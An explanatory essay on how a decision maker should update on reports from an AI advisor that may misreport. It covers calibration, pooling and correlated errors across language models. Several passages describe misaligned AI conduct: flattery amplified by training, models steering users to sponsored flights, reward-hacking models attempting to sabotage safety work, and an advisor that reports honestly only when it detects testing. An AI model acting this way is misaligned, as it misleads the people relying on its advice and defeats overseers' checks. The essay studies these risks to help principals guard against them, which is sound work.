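# Supra-Bayesian updating on advice from an AI that may report strategically

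## The problem of advice whose errors may be chosen

In supra-Bayesian updating, the person or institution making a decision (the principal) treats the stated opinion of a human expert or AI system (the advisor) as data, like a reading from an instrument. The principal then revises its own beliefs by Bayes' rule, using a model of how the advisor comes to report what it does. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the method from the 1970s on for human experts they assumed were honest. An AI advisor may not be honest, in which case the model has to cover errors the advisor chose as well as honest mistakes.

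Suppose an AI reviews a proposed change to a company's software and reports "safe" or "unsafe". Before reading the report, the principal believes the change is safe with probability 0.6. Deploying it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 4 if it is not, and not deploying yields 0. If the probability of safety is p, deploying has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so the principal deploys when p is at least 0.8. At 0.6 the expected value is −1, so without advice the principal does not deploy.

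Now suppose the AI reports "safe". It may have examined the change and found it safe, or it may want the change deployed and would have reported "safe" whatever it found. The principal can't tell which from the report alone, because the report is the same in both cases.

### How far the word "safe" should move the principal

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in its odds form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.6 is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The rule is then one multiplication:

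odds after the report = odds before × P("safe" | the change is safe) / P("safe" | the change is unsafe)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, so the principal should deploy only if the report "safe" has a likelihood ratio of at least 4/1.5, or about 2.7.

Take an honest AI that makes ordinary mistakes. It passes 90% of safe changes and, by oversight, 10% of unsafe ones. Its "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 9, which lifts the odds to 13.5 and the probability to 0.93, and the principal deploys. An AI that wants deployment and always writes "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.6. If the principal finds the two explanations equally probable, she should expect to read "safe" for 95% of safe changes and 55% of unsafe ones. The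 ratio is then about 1.7 and the probability 0.72, too low to deploy. (How to build such mixtures properly is a later subject.)

If the principal guesses wrong about the explanation, misplaced trust does more damage than misplaced distrust. Following the honest AI gives the principal an average payoff of 0.38 per change, compared with 0.6 for a reviewer that never erred, and distrusting that AI forfeits the 0.38. Following the AI that always says "safe" means deploying everything, which loses 1 per change.

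The percentages in this example form a small error process, which is the principal's model of how the advisor's reports depend on the truth, including mistakes and deliberate distortion. A single accuracy figure can't replace this model, because the AI that always says "safe" is right on 60% of changes even though its reports contain no information about which changes are safe.

If the AI gave probabilities instead of words, one could check whether it is calibrated, for example whether nine in ten of the changes it gives a 0.9 chance of being safe turn out safe. Calibration is a useful but weak property, because an AI that answered 0.6 for every change would also be calibrated if 60% of changes were safe.

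Suppose the AI gains whenever a change is deployed, and the principal knows it. If she deploys whenever the AI says "safe", the AI does best to say it every time. But if the AI says it every time, she does best to ignore it. In game theory, always saying "safe" and always ignoring the report are an equilibrium, because each policy is best given the other. To get honest reports, the principal needs an incentive-compatible arrangement, in which honest reporting is the AI's own best choice. For example, if the AI gained 1 from every deployment but lost 2 for every deployed change that failed, it would do better to report "unsafe" whenever it found a change unsafe.

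### Two literatures, each with half of the answer

A principal advised by an AI that may report strategically needs both a theory of how to learn from an expert whose evidence she can't inspect and a theory of experts with motives. Both exist, but they developed separately. In her 2008 survey *Learning from Experts*, the economist Irene Valsecchi reviewed both and judged their results "very poorly connected".

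The first is Bayesian decision theory, which includes the supra-Bayesian approach. The expert announces a probability, and the principal cannot break that number down into the evidence behind it. She treats it as the result of an experiment, an idea that Valsecchi traces to the decision analyst Peter Morris in 1974. To update, she must supply her own likelihood for each thing the expert might say. One way to do this is to imagine that an honest clairvoyant has told her the truth, for example that the change will fail, and then judge how probable it is that the AI would call the change safe. Her answer is her model of the expert. The model is subjective and can be wrong, but she doesn't need to know what the expert saw to form it. The approach does require the expert to be honest. It treats the expert as a mechanism that produces data and has no stake in what the principal does with them.

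Game theorists start with an expert who cares which action the principal takes. In their standard set-up, only the expert makes an observation, and nobody can verify the message the expert then sends. To work out what such an expert would say, they assume that both sides agree on the possible states of the world and on how probable each observation is in each state. They also assume that the prior beliefs, both sides' payoffs and the order of moves are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The principal lacks only the observation, so she can reason backwards from a message to the observations that would have made it worth sending.

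Valsecchi remarks that the insights of each approach can be read as the limits of the other. Most of the game-theoretic models have a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the principal ignores them, yet people rely heavily on experts. The Bayesian models explain this reliance but leave out the possibility that experts report strategically. Some work drew on both approaches. M. J. Bayarri and Morris DeGroot, on the Bayesian side, studied experts whose weight in a pooled forecast rises or falls with their success. An expert with almost no weight does best to put all its probability on one outcome, whatever it believes, while an expert with nearly all the weight never makes dramatic reports. So honesty can fail even among experts who care only about their future influence. Valsecchi also saw promise in models where the principal holds a set of likelihoods instead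 of one, since the set could represent different types of expert. He ends the survey by calling for work that combines subjective learning with strategic experts.

Neither game theory nor the Bayesian method fits an AI advisor. The principal can't list what the AI took into account or explain how that led it to report "safe", so she lacks the shared likelihoods that game theory requires. The AI's payoffs are not common knowledge either. Yet she has no grounds to assume the AI's honesty, which the Bayesian method takes for granted.

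*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a decision maker who estimates an unknown number with help from an advisor and sometimes a personal AI. She treats the advisor's recommendation as the true number plus noise and takes the weighted average that Bayes' rule prescribes. The advisor, however, may choose its recommendation to bring her decision as close as possible to its own target. In a simple case without the personal AI, her prior estimate is 0, the advisor's target is 1, and she gives the recommendation the same weight as her prior. The advisor recommends 2, and she settles on 1. If she gives the recommendation half the weight of her prior, the advisor recommends 3, and she again settles on 1. Discounting the advice does not help because the advisor anticipates the discount. She updates correctly given her model of the advisor, but the advisor entirely determines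 her decision because her model of its errors leaves out its motive.

Others have applied the game-theoretic half directly to AI. For example, *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) compares language models with the equilibrium reports of a sender whose bias is a fixed number. This provides a clean benchmark, but the principal in the running example doesn't know the bias.

### What an AI's incentives can be

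Modeling an AI's errors as motivated requires saying what it would mean for an AI to have a motive. Human experts may be motivated by their careers, fees and opinions. There are at least three candidate motives for an AI, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The reward used in training is the most direct reason an AI's errors may be chosen. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the AI to produce responses that score well. If the people prefer to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common whenever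 agreeing responses are over-represented among high-scoring responses. They then took questions to which the user had attached a wrong answer or a challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts.

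The same arithmetic applies to the software change. Suppose the developer who submits it clearly hopes to hear "safe", and that training has multiplied the odds of that answer by six, for safe and unsafe changes alike. An AI that used to pass 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones now passes 98% and 40%. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" report drops from 9 to about 2.5, even though the AI's ability to assess code hasn't changed. A principal who reads "safe" should now assign a probability of 0.79 that the change is safe, just below the threshold for deploying it.

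It is less clear how strong this pressure is in practice. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found only a weak taste for agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in a set of votes by users of an open website, but slightly negative in a set gathered from annotators in five countries. They also found other sources of pressure. For example, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14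 models.

These results are evidence against applying a single flattery discount to all AI advice. The distortion depends on who made the comparisons, the kind of question and what information the AI has about the person asking, so a principal has to estimate it for her own AI and task. The results do not refute the first study, which looked at reward models and only at users who were wrong.

A second candidate is the developer's revenue. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that suggested favoring the flights of sponsoring airlines. When the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models still recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models rarely lied about the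 facts. More often they praised the sponsored flight, left out a price or failed to mention the sponsorship, which a principal who checks advice only for false statements could miss.

In the flight experiment, the company's interest reached the advice through an instruction. Whether this happens in a given product is a question of fact. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and stated in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they "do not influence the answers". By the end of August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. The assistant in the experiment worked under a different arrangement, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's statement, but the revenue gives outsiders a reason to want that statement checked. In the running example, OpenAI's counterpart would be a vendor that earns a fee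 for every change deployed.

The third candidate is a goal that the AI picked up in training without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, the goal that developers set may be a poor proxy for the one they had in mind. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the AI may draw the wrong lesson from its training. One agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to that spot. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarizes a more worrying result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave models factual knowledge about ways to cheat a reward and then trained them on tasks where cheating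 was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The experiment was deliberately arranged and doesn't show how common such goals are in deployed systems, but it is enough to keep the probability of "the AI wants deployment" above zero.

### Distortion without an intention to deceive

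These problems can arise even if the AI isn't plotting. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that repeats a falsehood because training made it a likely continuation from one that favors the falsehood because of its expected misleading effect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door. Its owner concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. Something similar can happen in code review. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate code they have just written as more correct and less risky than the same code presented as coming from elsewhere.

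Whether the AI misreports by design or by trained habit does not matter for a single update. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the AI says "safe" when the change is unsafe, and an unsafe change that gets through does the same damage in either case. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically induce false beliefs to the signaler's advantage, without requiring intention.

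Whether an AI's errors are habitual or chosen matters once the principal responds to them. Suppose she starts to test every change submitted on a Friday. An AI that habitually reports "safe" will keep doing so on Fridays, so the tests will give a fairly good estimate of its errors on other days. A strategic advisor chooses its reports for their effect on the principal's decision or on its own reward. If it can tell which day it is, it may report accurately on Fridays, and the tests will then make it look more reliable than it is. But if the developer keeps retraining a habitual AI on which reports principals accepted, its habit will shift toward whatever gets accepted, and after enough rounds the habit may be hard to tell from a choice.

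## Updating on honest experts

An honest expert reports what it believes, so the principal only has to judge its competence. A principal who doubts her AI's honesty still needs to understand this simpler case, because she can't model how the AI might distort its report without first modeling what it would report honestly.

### An opinion as an observation

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of expert advice wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. It requires the principal to supply a likelihood for each report the expert might make, which takes more work for some forms of report than others. If an AI reports only "safe" or "unsafe", she needs two percentages, which are how often it says "safe" when that is true and how often it says so when that is false. If it reports a probability that a claim is true, she needs two probability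 distributions over the reported number, one for true claims and one for false ones.

*Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) gives a shortcut for updating on a calibrated expert's estimate of a quantity. The principal multiplies her own density (the curve that shows how probable she finds each value) by the expert's, point by point, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Suppose she wants to predict how many minutes of downtime a software change will cause. Her own estimate is a normal curve centered on 30 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI's is centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The combined estimate is a normal curve centered on 46 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. It is closer to the AI's estimate because the AI's is more precise, and it is narrower than either.

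Multiplying is right only if the two densities rest on separate evidence. The principal's density at a downtime of t minutes is h(t), and the probability of the AI's evidence x given that downtime is f(x | t). If x is independent of her own evidence once t is fixed, Bayes' rule makes her new density proportional to h(t) × f(x | t). An AI that started with no opinion about t has a density proportional to f(x | t), so multiplying its density by hers gives the same result. But if both of them have read the same incident report, multiplying counts it twice. If the AI merely repeated her own estimate, multiplying would shrink her standard deviation from 10 minutes to about 7 without giving her any information.

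The same issue arises with yes-or-no claims, where it is easier to miss. Suppose the AI judges a change from the code alone, starting from even odds, and reports a 0.9 probability that it is safe. The principal multiplies her odds of 1.5 by the AI's odds of 9, which raises her probability from 0.6 to 0.93. The honest AI in the running example had the same effect, because its "safe" report had a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose the AI knew that 60% of the company's changes are safe and had already allowed for this. Its 0.9 then reflects her evidence as well as its own, so she should adopt it. According to Valsecchi, the statistician Dennis Lindley called an expert calibrated when the principal adopts the expert's probability as her own.

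The difference between 0.93 and 0.90 hardly matters, but it can be large for rare events. If a fault affects one change in a hundred and the AI gives it a probability of 0.5, the principal should believe 0.5 if the AI has accounted for how rare the fault is and 0.01 if it hasn't. So she needs to know what information an AI's probability already takes into account before she can use it.

### Correcting a biased or overconfident expert

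Many experts are not calibrated in either sense, but their numbers are still usable. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give the example of a meteorologist who announces a 2/3 chance of rain on days when it rains only half the time. The forecasts are informative to someone who knows to read this meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2.

Lindley and his co-authors work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39. Log-odds can take any value, which suits the normal distribution. They also think it more reasonable to assume errors of constant size on this scale than on the probability scale, because people assess probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than probabilities near 1/2.

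Let x be the log-odds that the expert reports. Suppose that x is normally distributed with mean m1 when the claim is true and mean m0 when it is false, with the same variance v in both cases. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first normal curve at x divided by the height of the second. Taking logarithms leaves only the exponents:

ln(likelihood ratio) = [(x − m0)² − (x − m1)²] / 2v

The x² terms cancel when one multiplies out the squares, and the rest simplifies to

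ln(likelihood ratio) = (m1 − m0)/v × [x − (m1 + m0)/2]

The principal takes the report's distance from the midpoint of m1 and m0, where a report is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. She multiplies that distance by (m1 − m0)/v, which is large when the expert's reports on true and false claims lie far apart relative to their scatter, and adds the result to her own log-odds.

For example, four AIs might each report a probability of 0.8 that a change is safe. The principal starts with a probability of 0.6 and deploys the change if the updated probability is at least 0.8.

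| AI | m1 | m0 | v | Multiplier | Midpoint | Principal's probability after a report of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well scaled | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Leans toward "safe" | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Overconfident | 4 | −4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Underconfident | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |

The AI that leans toward "safe" reports log-odds that are too high by 1, so the principal subtracts 1. The overconfident AI doubles its log-odds, so she halves them. All four AIs report the same number, but she deploys only if the report comes from the well-scaled AI or the underconfident one.

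The four AIs are equally good at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. Each puts about 16% of changes on the wrong side of its own midpoint. They differ only in how they turn evidence into numbers, and the principal can undo that. She therefore loses no information from an honest expert's bias once she knows its size.

The investigator can even end up more confident than the expert. In Lindley and colleagues' example, she starts with a probability of 1/2, and the expert's reports, in log-odds, have means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1.25. The multiplier is 1.6, so a stated probability of 0.82 becomes 0.92. In the extreme case, if a meteorologist always gives a 0.6 chance of rain before rain and 0.4 before a dry day, a listener who hears 0.6 can be sure of rain.

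Under this rule, she should adopt the expert's number unchanged only when the multiplier is 1 and the midpoint equals her own prior log-odds, which would be 0.41 in the running example. An AI has such a midpoint if it has already allowed for the share of changes that are safe.

The variance v has two sources. One is variation in the expert's beliefs from one true claim to the next. The other is the gap between what the expert believes and says, which Lindley and his co-authors treat like the error of a measuring instrument. In their example, v is 1.25, with 1 coming from variation in belief and 0.25 from the gap. Asking the same expert again and averaging the answers reduces only the gap's contribution, so the multiplier could rise from 1.6 to no more than 2, however many times the expert is asked.

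It can be worth asking an expert about both a claim and its negation. For example, a person might give the claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3. The second answer implies a probability of 0.7 for the claim, and averaging the two on the log-odds scale gives 0.65. In this example, an investigator who also takes the person's skill into account arrives at 0.77. Averaging can also help with an AI that tends to overrate whatever a question asks about. If this tendency adds the same amount to the log-odds of both answers, averaging cancels it.

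### Two ways to combine several experts

With several experts, the principal needs the probability of the whole set of reports, given that the claim is true and given that it is false. These probabilities are easy to calculate if the experts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one expert's report does not help predict another's. The principal can then multiply the experts' likelihood ratios. If two independent AIs, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, report "safe", her odds rise from 1.5 to 121.5 and her probability to 0.99. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula of this kind for experts whom the decision maker considers independent both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

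They also ask what a decision maker can do if she is not ready to describe the reports in full. Suppose she will specify only the average report she expects from an AI, μ. Her own probability is p, and she wants a formula for her new probability after the AI reports q. They require the formula to be consistent, in that whatever the full distribution of reports turns out to be, some joint distribution of the event and the report would make the formula correct. The answer has to be a straight line:

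new probability = p + λ(q − μ)

The reason is that, before she hears the report, her expected new probability must equal her present one. Otherwise she would already know which way she would change her mind. The average of a linear function of q depends only on μ, while the average of a curved function depends on how widely the reports are spread, which she hasn't specified.

If she expects the AI's average report to match her own probability, the formula becomes (1 − λ)p + λq. This is a linear opinion pool, a weighted average of her opinion and the expert's, and it extends to several experts with a weight for each. With λ at 0.5, an AI's report of 0.9 moves her from 0.6 to 0.75. She still has to choose λ, which is the covariance between the report and the truth divided by the variance of the report, so she has to judge how closely the AI's reports track the truth.

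The two formulas behave very differently when experts agree. If two AIs report 0.9 and the principal gives them and herself equal weight, the linear pool yields 0.8, and it can never exceed the highest individual opinion. The product formula yields a probability higher than any of the individual opinions, because two independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion are stronger than either alone.

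### How the experts are related

In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) argues that no formula that uses only the experts' numbers can be right in general. His examples use an urn with 25 black and 25 white marbles. Carmen draws one, marks it with invisible ink, and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. The claim is that the marked marble is white. Carmen shows the jar to an expert, Ivy, who gives the claim a probability of 0.7 if she counts seven white marbles. Another expert, Zack, also inspects a jar, and a listener, Player, hears both experts' probabilities.

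In one version, Carmen replaces all nine unmarked marbles before showing the jar to Zack. The experts' evidence is then conditionally independent, so the product formula applies. If both experts report 0.7, Player should believe 0.84. This violates the natural principle that a listener should agree with experts who agree with each other. Weatherson defends the result on the grounds that Player knows exactly how many white marbles each expert saw, so the 0.84 follows from updating on the marbles themselves, without a special theory of expert opinion.

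In another version, Carmen replaces only some of the marbles. If she replaced none, Zack would see what Ivy saw, and his 0.7 would add nothing to hers. When she replaces some, the exact answer has no neat formula, but Weatherson finds that a weighted mixture of the product formula and a geometric pool, which averages the experts' log-odds, comes very close. The product formula's weight is the share of the evidence that is independent, and the geometric pool gets the rest.

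Finally, one expert may know more than the other. Carmen shows one expert a jar of 20 marbles, then removes ten unmarked ones and shows the rest to the other. The second expert is better informed, because fewer marbles could be the marked one. Player hears both opinions rounded to the nearest tenth but doesn't know which expert saw fewer marbles. The best response is usually to side with the expert whose opinion is further from the starting point of 0.5, since a strong opinion is a sign of strong evidence.

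| Relation between the experts | Both report 0.7 | One reports 0.6, the other 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent evidence | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| About half of the evidence in common | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| One better informed, Player doesn't know which | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Simple average, for comparison | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The marble example is a special case because each expert's probability reveals the evidence behind it, whereas an AI's report of 0.7 does not. With an AI, the principal still has to judge how her advisors' evidence is related, and agreement between them can still be strong additional evidence or none. The advice to follow the stronger opinion carries over less well, because it assumes that both experts deserve deference. If one of them is a miscalibrated AI, this advice would favor whichever was more overconfident, so the principal would have to correct for overconfidence first.

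Weatherson's product formula can also correct for a base rate that experts have all built into their numbers. Suppose two AIs both know that 60% of changes are safe, and each reports a 0.9 probability that a particular change is safe, based on otherwise independent evidence. Multiplying their odds of 9 gives 81, but this counts the base rate twice. Dividing by the base rate's odds of 1.5 removes one copy and leaves odds of 54, or a probability of about 0.98.

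### Errors that language models share

A principal can easily ask a second AI, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two AIs tend to make the same errors. Suppose each AI passes 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones. If they err independently, both pass 81% of safe changes and 1% of unsafe ones, so two "safe" reports have a likelihood ratio of 81. If instead each error by one AI is shared by the other half the time, both pass 85% of safe changes and 5% of unsafe ones, and the ratio falls to 17. The principal's probability that the change is safe is then 0.96 rather than 0.99, and the risk that she deploys an unsafe change is nearly five times what she would calculate by assuming independent errors.

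For numerical estimates there is a handy summary. If n advisors have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single advisor. Independent advisors would bring it down to 1/n. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisors. This effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many advisors the principal consults.

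Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured r, the correlation between two models' errors, for each pair of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro also calculated the mean without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, and it was 0.78.

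At r = 0.77, three models are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent advisors, and adding more such models would never raise this above 1.3. Averaging the three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%.

These figures are right for averaging, but they probably understate what a supra-Bayesian could learn from the three models. Every forecaster's error is measured from the same outcome, which pushes up the correlation between errors. For example, two forecasters might know nothing and answer 0.5 to every question, give or take a random 0.1. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no mistaken belief. To update, the principal needs the correlation between reports among true claims and, separately, among false claims, which Spiro doesn't report.

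The principal's update depends heavily on the size of that correlation. Suppose three well-scaled AIs, like the first in the table of four, each report 0.8. One such report takes the principal from 0.6 to 0.86, and three independent ones take her to 0.99. If the reports had a correlation of 0.77 given the truth, the three would count as only 1.2 reports and take her to 0.89.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. The true answer to each question is a fixed number, so the inflation from random outcomes does not arise. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and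 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from thirty different models would be worth about 1.65.

Repeated answers from a model scatter around that model's own mean for the question, which matches the distinction Lindley and his co-authors drew between belief and slippage. Averaging removes the scatter, but most of the error is in the mean. A team of thirty copies had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. Letting the copies debate reduced the spread within teams by 93% but left the error in the mean almost unchanged. A principal who sees thirty copies agree on an answer therefore learns little more than she would from one copy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

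The models in both studies are weaker than the best current ones, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models agree more in their errors. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but the link with accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A better model makes fewer errors, but another good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

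The same study shows that a model judging another model marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. Judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, and in some cases they clearly overrated models from their own company. If the principal uses one AI to estimate a weaker AI's error rate, she will tend to get a number that is too low.

Language models share many errors, but a correction fitted to one model would be wrong for another. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points on average, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was also smallest for Claude, at 8 points, and largest for Gemini, at 15. Because the models overestimate "yes", the same model could be too optimistic when asked whether a change is safe and too pessimistic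 when asked whether it will fail.

### Can the principal specify the likelihood?

The main practical objection to the supra-Bayesian method is that nobody can write down the likelihood it requires. Hartley and French favor the method, but in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (2020) they name this as the key difficulty in applying it. They add that the results are too sensitive to the inputs, and that practitioners have mostly used pools instead. Early Bayesian models treated all experts as interchangeable and ignored calibration, and they often produced highly overconfident results.

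The number of quantities required grows quickly with the number of experts. For five experts, the normal model needs ten means, five variances and ten correlations, even if the variances and correlations are the same for true and false claims. Weatherson notes that without such simplifications, the number of quantities describing how experts are connected roughly doubles with each new expert.

The shape of the curves can matter too. Under the normal model, a well-scaled AI that reports 0.9999 multiplies the principal's odds by about 10,000. If she replaces the normal curves with t-distributions that have three degrees of freedom and the same centers and scale, the same report multiplies her odds by less than 5. The t-distributions look similar in the middle but give extreme values more probability, so she now considers extreme reports fairly common whether or not the claim is true. A report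 of 0.8 still multiplies her odds by 3.6, compared with 4 under the normal model. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983) recommends t-distributions over normal ones for the related problem of combining several people's estimates of a quantity. The principal has little basis for choosing between the two curves except a record of how often the AI has been extremely confident and wrong.

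Such a record is the best answer to the objection. In the running example, the principal could give the AI 100 old changes that turned out to be unsafe and count how many it passes. If it passes 10, her estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Taking the rate to be anywhere from 4% to 16% leaves her between 0.97 and 0.89 after a "safe" report, and she deploys in every case. To reverse the decision, the rate would have to exceed about 34%. She doesn't need a precise likelihood, only one good enough to place her on the right side of the threshold. Test cases are also easier to get for an AI than for a human expert, who has limited time and may remember the old changes. (An AI may have met them in training, so she should use changes that were never public.)

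The most common way to use experts' records, as Hartley and French describe, is Cooke's Classical model, which asks experts questions whose answers the analyst already knows. It then weights each expert in a linear pool by the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for how specific the answers are. The model has performed well in more than 80 studies, but it often gives most experts a weight of zero. An expert with a consistent bias scores badly and is excluded, whereas a Bayesian would correct the bias and keep the information. Hartley and French's own method does this by stretching the intervals of overconfident experts. If an expert gives a median estimate of 30 minutes of downtime and an upper limit of 40, and the record shows that the gap between the two should be twice as wide, the corrected limit is 50.

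A program can learn the correction for language models. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected 11,355 resolved questions from two forecasting platforms. They trained a small language model to take a question and a larger model's forecast and return a corrected probability, with a measure of its uncertainty. The training used the outcomes and human forecasts of the same events. On questions that resolved after the larger models' training data ended, the corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from standard correction methods. The method needs no access to the forecasting model's inner workings, so a principal could apply it to a commercial AI.

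A calibrator like this estimates the probability of a claim given the report, so nobody has to write down a likelihood, but its output depends on how common true claims were among the cases it learned from. For example, if 60% of a company's changes are safe and its AI's "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 9, the calibrator learns to treat that report as a 0.93 probability of safety. For a team whose changes are safe only 20% of the time, the same likelihood ratio gives 0.69. To use the correction for that team, the principal has to divide out the old base rate and put in the new one. Calibration also doesn't supply knowledge that the AI lacks. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction to questions with known answers, it removed the models' overall bias but left their errors on individual questions.

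If the principal has few test cases for a new AI, she can use a hierarchical model to estimate its bias partly from data on similar AIs. The model treats each advisor's bias as a draw from a distribution that similar advisors share, and estimates that distribution along with the individual biases. Suppose earlier versions of an AI leaned toward "safe" by 0.5 in log-odds on average, with a variance of 0.25, and a few test cases suggest a lean of 1.5 for the new version, also with a variance of 0.25. Because the variances are equal, she weights the two sources equally and estimates a lean of 1. As test cases accumulate, she gives more weight to the new version's own record. Hartley and French combine this idea with a procedure that sorts experts into groups with similar opinions. For AI advisors, the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest grouping by company and architecture as a starting point.

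When even this is too demanding, the principal can use a simple pool. Hartley and French say pools are quick, transparent and easy to audit, and concede that either approach may do better depending on the context. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (1991) derives the best weights for experts who start from the same prior but see different data, including data that are not conditionally independent. The choice between a pool and a full model therefore depends partly on how much the principal knows. The objection to a full model is weak for a single honest AI with a few hundred graded cases, but strong for a panel of five AIs with no record of how often they err together. With such a panel, she would do better to average their log-odds and count the result as not much more than one opinion.

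## Adding motive to the model of the advisor's errors

A principal can correct an honest AI's bias once she knows its size. If the AI might want a particular decision, she also has to allow for reports it would have made regardless of what it found. The simplest way is to suppose that the AI is one of two types. She can't observe the type, so she assigns probability h to the AI being honest. An honest AI reports "safe" for 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones. The other type wants deployment and always reports "safe".

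If the change is safe, she will read "safe" when the AI is honest and correct, which has probability 0.9h, or when it wants deployment, which has probability 1 − h. These add up to 1 − 0.1h. If the change is unsafe, she will read "safe" when the AI is honest and mistaken (0.1h) or when it wants deployment (1 − h), which add up to 1 − 0.9h. Therefore

likelihood ratio of "safe" = (1 − 0.1h) / (1 − 0.9h)

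At h = 0.8 the ratio is 3.3, so the principal moves from 0.6 to 0.83 and deploys. At h = 0.5, the even mixture from the start of the running example, she reaches only 0.72 and doesn't deploy. She breaks even at a ratio of 8/3, where h is also about 0.72, by coincidence.

Philosophers use similar mixtures to study testimony, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the best-known ones. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source's reports don't depend on the truth. The AI that always says "safe" is an extreme case.

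### A ceiling on what expertise can buy

Suppose the honest type never made a mistake. It would then pass every safe change and no unsafe ones, and the likelihood ratio of "safe" would be

1 / (1 − h)

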